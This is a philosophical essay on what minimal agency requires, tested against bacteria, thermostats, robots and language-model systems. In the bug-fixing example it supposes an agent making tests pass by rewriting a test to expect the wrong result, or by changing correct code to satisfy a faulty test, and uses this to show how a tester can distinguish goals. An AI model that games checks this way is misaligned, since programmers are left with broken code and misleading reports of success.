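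The argument partly explains how learning could make behaviour a system's own, but the invasion game is a poor example of it. A designer who wants a defender that follows the arrows can program the moves directly, or she can set up a game that rewards them and let the defender learn. She can be almost as sure of the result either way, so it's hard to see how the second method gives her less control. Räz acknowledges that the outcome of learning is predictable here, and that the designers also chose the network's structure and its learning rule. He thinks the solution is to make the model more complex in the right way, by letting it change both of these too.

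The instrumental view leads to a different conclusion about this defender. Its move doesn't affect which arrow it sees next, and its learning rule strengthens only the link that has just earned a reward. Since there are only two moves, a missed reward also reveals which one was correct. The defender has learned in much the same way as AlexNet, whose finished network is likewise neither its designers' choice nor an accident. Räz claims only that learning is necessary for agency, so AlexNet doesn't refute him. But if having a learned mechanism were enough to make the defender's moves actions, AlexNet's labels would be actions too.

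Wong raises a doubt that applies to both Butlin and Räz. We can distinguish a machine's learned outputs from those caused by a glitch in its circuits, but he points out that this doesn't show that the learned outputs are active in any substantial way. Similarly, we can distinguish a knee-jerk reflex from a muscle spasm without thinking that the person did either. Butlin has more to say in response than Räz, because he requires an output to depend on the results of the system's earlier outputs, and a knee doesn't jerk because of anything that jerking achieved in the past. Someone could still insist that DQN's joystick movements are elaborate reflexes shaped by practice. To reject that description, we would need to know what else a reflex lacks, and whether a machine could have it.

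## What minimal agency requires

A theory of minimal agency has to explain how a deliberate kick differs from a knee-jerk, without setting conditions that a swimming bacterium couldn't meet. Some philosophers of biology think that an action must help sustain the system that performs it. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that an action must come from the whole organism, which a knee-jerk doesn't. On the traditional view, the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the action. Other philosophers list functions that a system must perform to be an agent, or treat agency as a matter of degree. The theories mostly agree about people and rocks but disagree about bacteria, thermostats and robots.

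### Three conditions based on self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), complain that most definitions of an agent use words like "sensing", "goal" and "action" without explaining them. They start from a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions, all of which a system must meet to be an agent.

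The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a living cell makes the membrane that separates it from the water outside. Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with a regress argument. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This argument shows that observers can't have drawn every agent's boundary, but they could still have drawn some.

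The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of what it does. It is tempting to say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path, and gravity and air resistance determine most of it in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the ability to change the terms of the interaction. In simplified notation, they write

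dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

where S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. Both also depend on background conditions, and p stands for the conditions that the agent can alter. The third equation applies only at certain times. The diver's muscles change whether she has ground under her feet, and after that she falls like anyone else.

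The third condition is normativity. A person's Parkinson's tremor comes from their own body, but it isn't an action because it isn't guided by any of their goals or norms. A norm is something the system can fail to meet. A planet can't violate the law of gravity, so gravity isn't a norm for planets. The norm must also come from the system itself, not from an observer's opinion of how well the system is doing.

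Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
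| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judgment about agency applies to a particular interaction. A kitten isn't an agent when its mother warms it, because she does the work, but it could be one a minute later when it crawls back to her.

Their full definition describes one kind of organisation that can meet all three conditions. It defines an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Any of them would run down in isolation. The network must also change how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

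### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a moment, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It swims for longer before tumbling when the sugar concentration has been rising. Suppose, to simplify, that it can swim only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and that its runs last two seconds going up and one second going down. An average pair of runs then takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down, so it gains 20 micrometres every three seconds. It needs no information about where the sugar is. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it detects only a series of rising and falling concentrations.

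The bacterium is an individual because its chemical reactions produce its membrane and its enzymes, which in turn keep the reactions going. It is the source of the interaction because it changes how often it tumbles, which changes the concentrations it encounters. It has a norm of its own because this network of reactions breaks down without food, so swimming up the gradient is better for the bacterium regardless of what any observer thinks.

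The example of the bacterium in the table works only because the way it swims depends on its metabolism. Suppose instead that its sugar sensor followed a fixed rule, whatever was happening in the rest of the cell, and also drew it towards a sweetener that it couldn't digest. The sensor would then resemble a thermostat attached to a cell. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must regulate its behaviour as a whole, and that a subsystem with a fixed rule is more like an outside constraint. They leave open how to treat reflexes, which are useful to an organism but work independently of the rest of it.

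The sweetener also shows a problem with the definition's wording. Swimming towards the sweetener wouldn't maintain anything, so taken literally, the definition wouldn't count it as an action. But a system with norms must be able to act and fail. The definition presumably needs to require only that this kind of behaviour *usually* helps to maintain the system.

A harder objection is that animals sometimes act in ways that destroy them. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet stinging looks like something the bee does. If the sting counts as an action because it helps maintain the colony, then the colony seems to be the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues have a more promising reply in the case of people, because they allow norms unrelated to biological survival. Habits, for example, can sustain themselves, since acting on a habit usually strengthens it. This helps with a smoker, whose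 smoking maintains the habit while damaging the body, but it's less clear that it helps with the bee.

### Where thermostats and robots fail

The thermostat fails on individuality because its parts don't keep one another in existence and would last for years if stored separately. It fails on normativity because a cold room is a failure only for the people in it, and nothing happens to the thermostat. Whether it satisfies asymmetry depends on how we model it. If we treat the heater's being on or off as a condition of the interaction, the thermostat changes that condition. If we treat it as one more variable, the equations become symmetrical again. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeller's choice, so their account still depends partly on the observer's frame.

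They say that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts are physically attached and the whole does something its designer finds useful. Neither fact gives the robot an identity or norms of its own. They also recommend that researchers stop treating systems that only optimise an externally fixed function as models of agency. That would exclude the game player, whose score doesn't affect whether it keeps running.

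A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is harder to exclude. It can drive only while its battery has charge, and the battery regains charge only if the robot drives to the charger. Each process would stop without the other, so the two seem to form a small network of the required kind, and turning towards the charger helps to maintain it. Defenders of the definition could object that this activity doesn't produce the robot's motor or battery, whereas a bacterium makes its own parts, but the definition doesn't require a system to do so. It allows for networks of habits or of brain activity, which don't make neurons either. Defenders could also say that a robot with a flat battery isn't dead, because anyone can recharge it. This distinguishes it from most organisms, although some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores and then revive.

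In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) goes much further and argues that AI systems in general meet all three conditions. He says they are distinct from their environment in both hardware and software, use computing resources to affect it, and have programmed goals such as reducing errors or increasing reward. But Longin also explains that the norms must come from the system and that its individuality can't depend on an observer. A goal supplied by a programmer doesn't obviously come from the system, so his argument works only for a weaker version of the theory, in which the source of the goal doesn't matter.

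### Stricter versions

The philosopher Alvaro Moreno defends a version that ties agency more closely to chemistry. As Barandiaran and colleagues report, he and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo proposed in 2000 that the simplest agents are chemical systems that actively control the conditions at their own boundary to maintain themselves. Their example is a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane, against the direction they would drift. Pumping can keep the cell from taking in so much water that it bursts. It uses energy that the cell gets from other reactions, whereas passive osmosis uses none of the cell's energy and isn't an action.

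This version easily excludes the charging robot, which has no metabolism, but it also excludes, by definition, any agent not made of self-producing chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the restriction. They think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they expect self-sustaining networks could exist in nervous systems, in habits and perhaps in societies. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses this feature of their account to argue that groups, and people combined with machines, could be autonomous agents. She thinks theories based on intention can't support this conclusion.

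López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, ask for more than self-maintenance. They distinguish four things that biologists often run together:

- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes
- goal-directedness, in which its activity tends to keep it viable
- agency, in which it anticipates, and selectively changes its interaction with the environment in the light of possible futures
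- open-endedness, in which it can also rebuild its sensors, its means of acting and its norms.

Time matters here because the parts of a cell work and wear out at different rates. An enzyme can speed up a reaction many times before it breaks down, and by then the cell needs to have made a replacement. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a self-producing system that persists already has a primitive form of anticipation, and that agency begins when this anticipation guides how it deals with its surroundings. The swimming bacterium might qualify, since a rising concentration now is a sign of more sugar ahead. But if responding to a sign of a later benefit is enough, anticipation is a weak condition that adds little to those Barandiaran and colleagues already set.

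López-Díaz and Gershenson consider the 2009 account too permissive, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all have stable or recurring behaviour. This objection seems unfair as it stands. A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising the wax it burns, but it does nothing to find more wax, so it fails the asymmetry condition. A thermostat fails the condition that a system's norms be its own. The charging robot is better evidence that the account is too permissive.

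Barandiaran still defends the approach in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), which argues that goals take the place of equilibria in autonomous systems. This helps distinguish a system like the pendulum, which comes to rest at equilibrium, from a bacterium, which is dead when it is at chemical equilibrium with its surroundings.

### Whether a machine's norms belong to its designer

The central argument against machine agency in this tradition is that a machine's norms aren't its own. *Machine Intentions* describes a sceptic who asks how an artefact could act of its own accord when its design specification completely determines its purpose. On this view, a Mars rover's behaviour merely extends the agency of the roboticists who built it.

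An obvious reply is that organisms didn't choose their norms either. Natural selection gave the bacterium its need for sugar, much as an engineer gave the thermostat its rule. If agency requires a norm to originate in the system that follows it, bacteria don't qualify either, and people probably don't, since they didn't choose to feel hunger.

Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that only the norm's present role matters, not its origin. The bacterium's norm is its own because the bacterium will die if it doesn't meet that norm. Suppose engineers assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule. It would need sugar as much as any other bacterium, and it would be strange to say that only the natural one swims towards food. A thermostat that formed by accident in a scrapyard would have no designer, but a cold room still wouldn't matter to it. So the sceptic seems to be wrong to focus on whether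 a system has a designer. A theory that relies on history, like Butlin's, would judge these cases differently.

If the present role is what matters, a machine could have norms of its own as long as its activity kept it in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and look to artificial protocells and robots with self-sustaining habits. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a thermostat's purpose comes from outside it, but deny that testing for an outside purpose could by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They also note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

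A trading program that pays for its own server from its profits, and stops running when the money is gone, would be a difficult case. Its designer chose profit as its goal, but the program's survival now depends on making one. Anyone who thinks this is too easy a way to acquire norms must explain how earning money for electricity differs from an organism finding sugar. They might say that the program's existence isn't precarious in the right way, since somebody could store a copy and run it later.

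A deeper objection is that survival may not create norms at all. A hurricane also keeps itself going, because its winds help evaporate the seawater that fuels it. It weakens over land, but it doesn't follow that it *ought* to stay at sea. If the processes in a hurricane form the right kind of network, Barandiaran and colleagues seem committed to saying that land is bad for it. They can still deny that it is an agent, since it doesn't steer. But if "bad" means only that the hurricane will stop, it's not obvious why it means more for a bacterium.

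### Burge and the behaviour of whole organisms

Burge's notion of primitive agency, which Pollon examines in detail in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), doesn't require a system to maintain itself or to have mental representations. Burge thinks that philosophers "hyper-intellectualize" agency when they limit it to creatures with beliefs and intentions, and that it probably extends to single-celled organisms like amoebae and paramecia. He starts from examples that seem active, such as swimming, eating, mating and navigating. He suggests that their common feature is functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not only from its subsystems.

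Distinguishing what a whole organism does from what only a part of it does gives a plausible answer about the knee-jerk, which goes through a local nerve circuit. When a paramecium eats, the whole animal rotates so that its mouth faces the food, but only a part of it is at work when proteins pass through its membrane. Burge puts shivering, coughing and sneezing in a middle category, in which the whole organism behaves but doesn't normally act, because the behaviour isn't coordinated with its central capacities.

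Pollon objects that nobody knows what the central capacities of a paramecium are. In larger animals we can point to the central nervous system. The closest thing in a single cell is its nucleus, but the nucleus helps regulate almost everything the cell does. If control by the nucleus made behaviour into action, all of a paramecium's behaviour would be action, and the distinction between the two would disappear. Burge could answer that he offers a rough guide based on examples, not a definition, and that biologists will fill in the details. Pollon replies that the account then fits whatever biologists find, which makes it trivial.

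Pollon's reply seems right about the theory but less damaging to the examples. Turning to face food looks different from passing proteins through a membrane, even if nobody has yet described the difference well. Pollon's own proposal describes it in a more testable way. He argues that very simple organisms, including the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*, respond to several, often conflicting, features of their environment and move towards the best place overall. He calls this utopic behaviour and takes it to be the basic biological form of agency. A biologist could refute the claim for a particular organism by showing that the organism always responds to one feature at a time.

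Wong suggests that primitive agency might leave room for artificial agents, because it requires neither reasons nor a mind. In one respect a robot fits Burge's account better than a paramecium does. A robot vacuum cleaner often has a single processor that coordinates its wheels and brushes, so it has an identifiable centre, and we can distinguish driving around a chair from blowing a fuse. But the processor may also control the cooling fan and the status light, which raises the same problem as the nucleus did.

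The word "functioning" is a greater obstacle to counting a robot as an agent. For Burge, behaviour typically has a biological function, meaning that it contributes to survival for mating. A robot's driving has only the function its makers gave it, so whether primitive agency extends to artefacts depends on whether artificial functions count. Burge's examples can't settle that because they all come from biology. If artificial functions do count, one could accept the robot as an agent, but the thermostat would still be doubtful because it has so little to coordinate.

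Fulda argues that if agency presupposes cognition, we have to describe bacteria as either automata or full thinkers, and neither description fits. He instead defines agency as an organism's capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that its surroundings offer. This definition suits a swimming bacterium, but it raises the question of whether a patch of dirt is an affordance for a vacuum cleaner.

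### The standard theory of action

Most philosophers of action have studied people. According to the standard theory, developed chiefly by Donald Davidson, behaviour is an action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. For example, a woman walks to the fridge because she wants a drink and believes there is one inside. Her desire and belief cause her to walk there, and they also explain why doing so is reasonable from her point of view.

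An agent can do things it doesn't intend. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He intended to turn on the light but not to alert the burglar, although the two are the same action under different descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson required an action to be intentional under some description. A knee-jerk isn't intentional under any description, so it isn't an action on his account.

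The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude another of his examples. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and the movement satisfied the desire, but he didn't let go of the rope on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to specify the right kind of causation.

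The theory doesn't rule out machines by itself, because it leaves open which things have beliefs and desires. Longin argues that current machines don't qualify because their states are about things only as a map is, through the people who make or interpret it. Someone who follows Dennett would say that a chess program has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its moves well. People who accept the same theory of action can therefore disagree about whether the program is an agent.

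Dung adopts a more specific test of belief, from Newen and Starzak. A system must be able to combine its information with different motives and with other information, and to revise it on new evidence. The information must also have some internal structure. The thermostat's reading fails this test because the thermostat can use it for only one thing. A program that learns a model of its environment does better, since it could use the same fact about where a door leads to reach one goal or to avoid another. Dung doesn't think such beliefs are enough for intentional agency, because the reasons they provide must also be the system's own. He proposes that a system meets this condition if it can reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them, but he leaves open whether there are other ways to meet it.

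Simple animals are a serious problem for the standard theory. Pollon notes that Davidson thought animals could not act because the necessary mental states require language. Few people would accept this about a dog that digs up a bone. Philosophers can extend the theory to dogs by allowing beliefs without language, but extending it to bacteria would leave the word "belief" with almost no content. The theory is also hard to apply to some human actions, because it's hard to find a belief and a desire that explain them. Wong mentions expressive actions, such as jumping for joy, and actions below the level of intention, such as idly moving one's tongue.

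A defender of the standard theory could reply that it explains intentional action, and that a bacterium does something simpler. This is probably the best reply, but it means the theory is no longer a theory of minimal agency.

### Whether an agent must be conscious

The claim that agents need mental states is different from the claim that they need consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. People sometimes confuse the two, but a system might store and revise information in the way Newen and Starzak describe without feeling anything.

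The main reason to require consciousness comes from our own experience. Raising an arm feels different from having it rise when a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain, and this contrast is part of how we understand the difference between doing something and having it happen to us. Longin also describes accounts of animal agency that require a body, simple intentional states, the ability to start moving and some form of subjectivity. If subjectivity means conscious experience, these accounts exclude a thermostat, and perhaps every existing machine.

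A feeling of acting could be a sign of action without being part of what action is. Drivers change gear while thinking about something else, and they seem to be acting even when they notice nothing about the movement. Someone who holds that agents must be conscious could reply that such a driver is still conscious, so the case shows only that an agent need not be conscious of each action. That is fair, but the feeling of acting then gives the requirement little support.

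Dung treats agency and consciousness as separate concepts. He argues that consciousness is so hard to investigate that a theory based on it would make agency equally hard to identify, and that a separate concept of agency can explain differences between systems that consciousness doesn't. These are good reasons to want a concept of agency that doesn't mention consciousness, but they aren't evidence that an unconscious system could have every capacity of a human agent. Dung says that this remains an open empirical question. Reflecting on one's reasons may require consciousness, but swimming towards sugar doesn't, unless the bacteria that do it are conscious.

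### Functional conditions and degrees of agency

Other accounts define an agent by what it can do and don't require it to be alive or have a mind. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an interaction directly causing the change. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

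A simple thermostat passes the first test but fails the other two, since it responds only to temperature and its rule never changes. The game player passes the first and third while it is learning, and the second if it keeps calculating between percepts. But Floridi and Sanders apply their conditions relative to a level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features an observer considers. Someone who sees only the screen sees the player's rules change with practice, while someone who reads the code sees a fixed procedure for updating stored numbers, and at that level the rules stay the same. The conditions are precise once the level is fixed, but they give no reason to think that any one level reveals whether the machine really acts.

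Dung describes a system's agency as a profile with five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, from reliably seeking out or maintaining some state to choosing actions by the value of their outcomes
- autonomy, from starting to act without a prompt to relying on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in
- efficacy, or how far it can affect the world without a person's help
- planning, or how far ahead it can look, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value as the minimum
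- intentionality, or acting for reasons that are its own.

His descriptions suggest roughly the following scores for three simple machines.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Image classifier | Game player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal, if keeping a temperature steady is enough | None | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal: runs unprompted but learns nothing | None: waits for a picture | Higher: runs unprompted and learns |
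| Efficacy | High: heats a real room unaided | None: a person has to use the label | Low: affects only a game |
| Planning | None | None | Minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | None |

The thermostat scores higher than the game player on efficacy. Dung counts one system as having more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, neither the thermostat nor the game player has more agency than the other, though both have more than the classifier.

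Efficacy is the least convincing of Dung's five dimensions. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they depend on others to affect the world. But moving a mind from a working body to a paralysed one seems to change what it can achieve, not how much of an agent it is. The planning dimension follows Butlin in requiring learning, so a system that plans many steps ahead but has never learned scores zero on it.

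Longin prefers a single scale, running from the undemanding notion of agency he takes from Barandiaran and colleagues to Davidson's, with other sets of criteria in between. For the middle, he proposes a minimal theory of mind, which psychologists use to explain how young children and apes can predict behaviour without a full concept of belief. A system with this ability links other agents' movements to goals and keeps track of where those agents last encountered an object. This is an odd test of agency, because a solitary animal could act all its life without predicting anyone, though it may well be a useful measure of social skill. A single scale also seems inadequate because the thermostat and the game player each score higher than the other on some dimension.

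For Dung, a system is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed. The other four dimensions of its profile only describe what kind of agent it is. He argues that a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on all four, since acting independently has no point without a goal to pursue. He concludes that a robot that chooses its movements at random isn't an agent, even though it could run unaided and knock things over.

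The yes-or-no verdict on the thermostat therefore depends entirely on the first row of the table. Dung requires a system to aim for a state in many different kinds of situation and to maintain it against disturbance. The thermostat can keep a room at the set temperature when a window is open or the night is cold, but not when a candle is under its sensor. Whether that counts as "many different kinds of situation" is a matter of degree. A supporter of self-maintenance would reject the test altogether because it leaves out whose goal the system pursues, and would find no reason in the rest of the profile to change their mind.

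### Facts about the system and uses of the word

Some of these disputes are about facts that an experiment could settle. Biologists can test whether a bacterium's swimming depends on the state of its metabolism, or whether *Daphnia* weighs light against warmth. Engineers can test whether a program uses the same stored information for different goals. Whether a system is conscious is also a question of fact, though nobody has a reliable test for it.

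Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people could know every detail of the charging robot and still disagree about whether recharging counts as self-maintenance, perhaps because they need the concept for different purposes. A biologist explaining how chemistry gave rise to things that look after themselves has good reason to care whether a system produces its own parts. Someone predicting what a machine will do when an obstacle blocks its way has more use for goal-directedness, wherever the goal came from. Someone deciding whether to blame an agent will want to know whether it could consider its reasons.

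Dung allows for two views of these disagreements. On the pragmatic view, the best account of agency is the one most useful for the purpose at hand, so the biologist and the machine's supervisor needn't disagree. On the metaphysical view, agency has a nature of its own, and an account's usefulness is evidence that it describes that nature correctly. Wong is optimistic that "agency" refers to something real, because psychologists and neuroscientists already have a successful science of action. But much of that science concerns animals with nervous systems, so it can't easily show whether bacteria or thermostats belong to the same kind.

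Pollon requires an account of agency to be open to refutation, which suggests a practical test for disputes over whether a system is an agent. Each side can say what discovery about the system would change its verdict. If neither side can name one, they are probably disagreeing about how the word "agent" should be used rather than about the system.

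## Judging language-model systems

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. People build three quite different systems from such models:

- A text predictor is a model trained only to predict the next token in existing documents.
- A chatbot is a model with further training in answering people, inside a program that passes messages between the model and a user.
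- A language-model agent is a model run in a loop with memory and tools, so that its outputs cause actions whose results it then reads.

Someone who asks whether a language model is an agent could mean any of these, and the tests give different results for each.

### Weights, running instances and whole systems

The narrowest boundary encloses only the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Weights stored on a disk receive no input and produce no output, so they can't perceive or act. A wider boundary encloses one running instance, a computer applying the weights to a particular text. The percept is the text, and the output is a list of probabilities for possible next tokens. A separate sampling step then picks a token, usually with some randomness. If the sampler is outside the boundary, the model only supplies probabilities and doesn't select a token. It seems better to put the sampler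 inside, since it does little except follow those probabilities.

The widest boundary also includes the loop program, the tools and any notes the system keeps. This is the natural boundary for a language-model agent, because without the loop and the tools the model's text would have no effect on anything else. It also helps with counting agents, because a company can use one set of weights for thousands of conversations at once, each with different percepts. If these are agents, there are presumably thousands of them, as with the copied robots.

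Even a text predictor can run in a closed loop. As Butlin notes, when people use one to write a long passage, the computer immediately adds each output to the input. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, the next input shows exactly which of them came out, so the predictor's empowerment at each step can be as high as

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

compared with one bit for the thermostat. But the predictor influences only its own text, and if we count that text as part of the system, the figure falls to zero. A chatbot's replies also influence what a person types next, and an agent's commands change files that would exist without it.

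### One task through the loop

Suppose a shop's program is meant to subtract discounts from prices. A programmer has written a test that enters a price of 100 and a discount of 10 and checks that the result is 90. The test fails, and the programmer asks a language-model agent to find and fix the fault. The agent's state is the transcript, a growing text that contains the request, every command so far and every result.

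| Step | Percept | State | Goal at this step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request | The request | Find out which test fails | Run all the tests |
| 2 | A report: expected 90, got 110 | Adds the command and the report | Find the faulty code | Open the discount file |
| 3 | A line that adds the discount to the price | Adds the file's contents | Correct the line | Change the plus to a minus |
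| 4 | Confirmation of the change | Adds the edit | Check the repair | Run all the tests |
| 5 | The first test passes, but an invoice test now fails: expected 95, got 105 | Adds the new report | Find out why the repair broke something | Open the invoice file |
| 6 | A line that enters a discount of −5 | Adds that file's contents | Remove the workaround | Change −5 to 5 |
| 7 | Confirmation of the change | Adds the second edit | Check again | Run all the tests |
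| 8 | Every test passes | Adds the final report | Finish | Tell the programmer and stop |

Somebody had worked around the original fault by entering a negative discount, so that 100 + (−5) gave the correct 95. After the first repair, the program calculated 100 − (−5) = 105. The agent's action therefore caused the percept at step 5, which changed what it did next. The agent perceives and acts in the sense used for the simple machines.

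The goals at each step are harder to establish. Models often write a sentence such as "I need to find the faulty code" before they issue a command, but that sentence is also an output and may not describe what produced the command. The overall goal came from the programmer. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) points out that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, and that the agents are free mainly to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

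As with the game player that ran past its coin, it's also unclear which overall goal the behaviour tracks. The programmer wants a correct program, but an agent could also make the first test pass by changing it to expect 110. The successful run above fits both "make the program correct" and "make the tests pass". To tell these goals apart, a tester could include an incorrect test, such as one that expects 80 for a price of 100 and a discount of 10. An agent that tracks correctness should report the bad test, whereas one that tracks passing tests might rewrite the program to satisfy it.

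### Persistence and METR's time horizon

The model in this loop keeps no state of its own. If it receives the same text twice, it calculates the same probabilities, whatever it has processed in between. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls such a model a stateless inference engine and contrasts it with an agent, which places the model in a persistent loop of perception, reasoning and action. In the bug-fixing task, the loop program carries information forward by sending the model the whole transcript at every step. If the program erased the transcript after step 4, the model would have no record of the request or the repair.

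A chatbot works in the same way during a conversation, with the messages as its transcript. Each new conversation is a reset unless the chatbot's program saves something between them. Whether the system keeps running is a separate matter. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it starts acting only when somebody prompts it. Language-model agents can take many steps after a single request. But Ferreira (2026) observes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, that a user's request, a schedule or some other outside event still activates most of them. An agent scheduled to run the tests every night resembles the payroll program that starts itself once a month.

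The third kind of persistence is keeping an aim. The invoice error gives some evidence of it, because the agent returned to its task after a setback. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models handle long tasks by their time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. It warned that METR's current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

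The horizon is mainly a measure of competence. A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long the system runs. The system might finish such a task in one hour, or spend two days failing at it. Running for a long time doesn't show competence, since a thermostat can run for twenty years without being able to do any of METR's tasks. The horizon does have some bearing on persistence, because a system that lost track of its aim after a few steps would probably fail most tasks that take a person a whole day.

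### Whether predicting text is a goal

Butlin argued in 2022 that text predictors such as the original GPT-3 are not agents. On his instrumental view, an agent must have learned to produce outputs for what they make possible later. During training, a text predictor guesses the next word of a document and then receives the actual next word, whatever it guessed, so it can't learn to exploit the effects of its guesses. When people use the finished model to write long passages, each output does affect the next input. Choosing words for their later effects could then be useful, but the model didn't learn to do this in training.

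Some programs look ahead before they commit to a word. A translation program may use beam search, which builds several promising sentences and outputs the most probable one. Butlin says that this isn't enough for agency, because the program's real output is the whole sentence, and it doesn't pick that sentence to influence what it will receive next. He adds that a text predictor might learn to do something similar internally, but that this wouldn't be agency either if it served only to predict the next word.

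Dung takes the contrary view that we can best predict what a sufficiently complex text predictor will do by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. He counts anything with minimal goal-directedness as an agent, so such a predictor would be one. It would have no autonomy, because it does nothing until prompted, and no efficacy, because it only produces text for people to use.

This verdict is hard to accept, because Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, and a text predictor seems no different. The predictor produces probabilities when it receives a text, and it doesn't restore any state of the world after a disturbance. Describing it as predicting text accurately is very useful, but that doesn't show that it has a goal, since describing a calculator as adding correctly is also very useful.

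A system that pursued accurate prediction might also find other ways to achieve it, such as writing repetitive text to make its own later predictions easier. Training on prediction didn't reward this, because the training documents stayed the same whatever the model predicted. Some models do get stuck repeating themselves, but this could easily be more like a habit than a strategy. Butlin's position is therefore the stronger one for models trained only on prediction. Such a model might still contribute to an agent, because it may predict the results of actions very well.

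### Training on whole tasks

According to Butlin, a language system would need two things that text prediction lacks in order to select outputs for the sake of later ones. Some of its outputs during training must affect later inputs, and it must have a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Developers now train many models in a way that seems to provide both. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model improves by interacting with real and synthetic environments. OpenAI's 2025 model card for its GPT-OSS models describes reinforcement learning that taught them to reason and use tools.

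The bug-fixing task shows why this could matter. Suppose a model attempts thousands of such tasks in training and receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Opening a file never earns a reward by itself, but runs in which the model opens the right file succeed more often, so training makes that action more likely in similar situations. The model then opens files partly because doing so helped it succeed in training. On the instrumental view, this distinguishes an agent from a system that only predicts what programmers usually type.

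Whether chatbots are agents is less clear. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its responses, as judged by human users. If a whole reply counts as one action, each episode contains a single action, and the chatbot resembles a bandit learner, which Butlin generally doesn't count as an agent. If each token counts as an action, every token changes the model's next input, and the reward is based on the whole sequence, so the chatbot seems to meet both conditions. The training is the same on either description, so the verdict here depends on the choice of variables.

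If developers trained a second model only to predict the text of an agent's successful runs, that model might fix the shop's program with the same eight steps. On the instrumental view, it would still be a supervised copy and not an agent, unless it selected its actions in some other suitable way.

Butlin describes how a chatbot could take instrumental actions. It would learn from human dialogue how people respond to different remarks, evaluate the possible future states of a conversation, and combine its predictions with those evaluations to choose a reply. A language-model agent might do the same when it writes out several possible repairs and considers what each would break. Its knowledge would come from predicting text, but its choice would depend on the expected results. It is hard to tell from the written reasoning alone whether this is what happens, because a model could learn to write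 such passages without their content determining its choice.

The causal test in *Discovering Agents* is easier to apply. The test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the usual command for running a program's tests is changed so that it only prints a help page. A capable agent would probably read the page, find the new command and use it. It can do this with frozen weights, because the new information enters through the transcript. Unlike the game player, a language-model agent may therefore pass the causal test after its training has stopped.

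### Measuring effort with blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model works towards a goal from how capable it is. A model may build a poor tower because it can't measure blocks accurately, or because it can but doesn't bother. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

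GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

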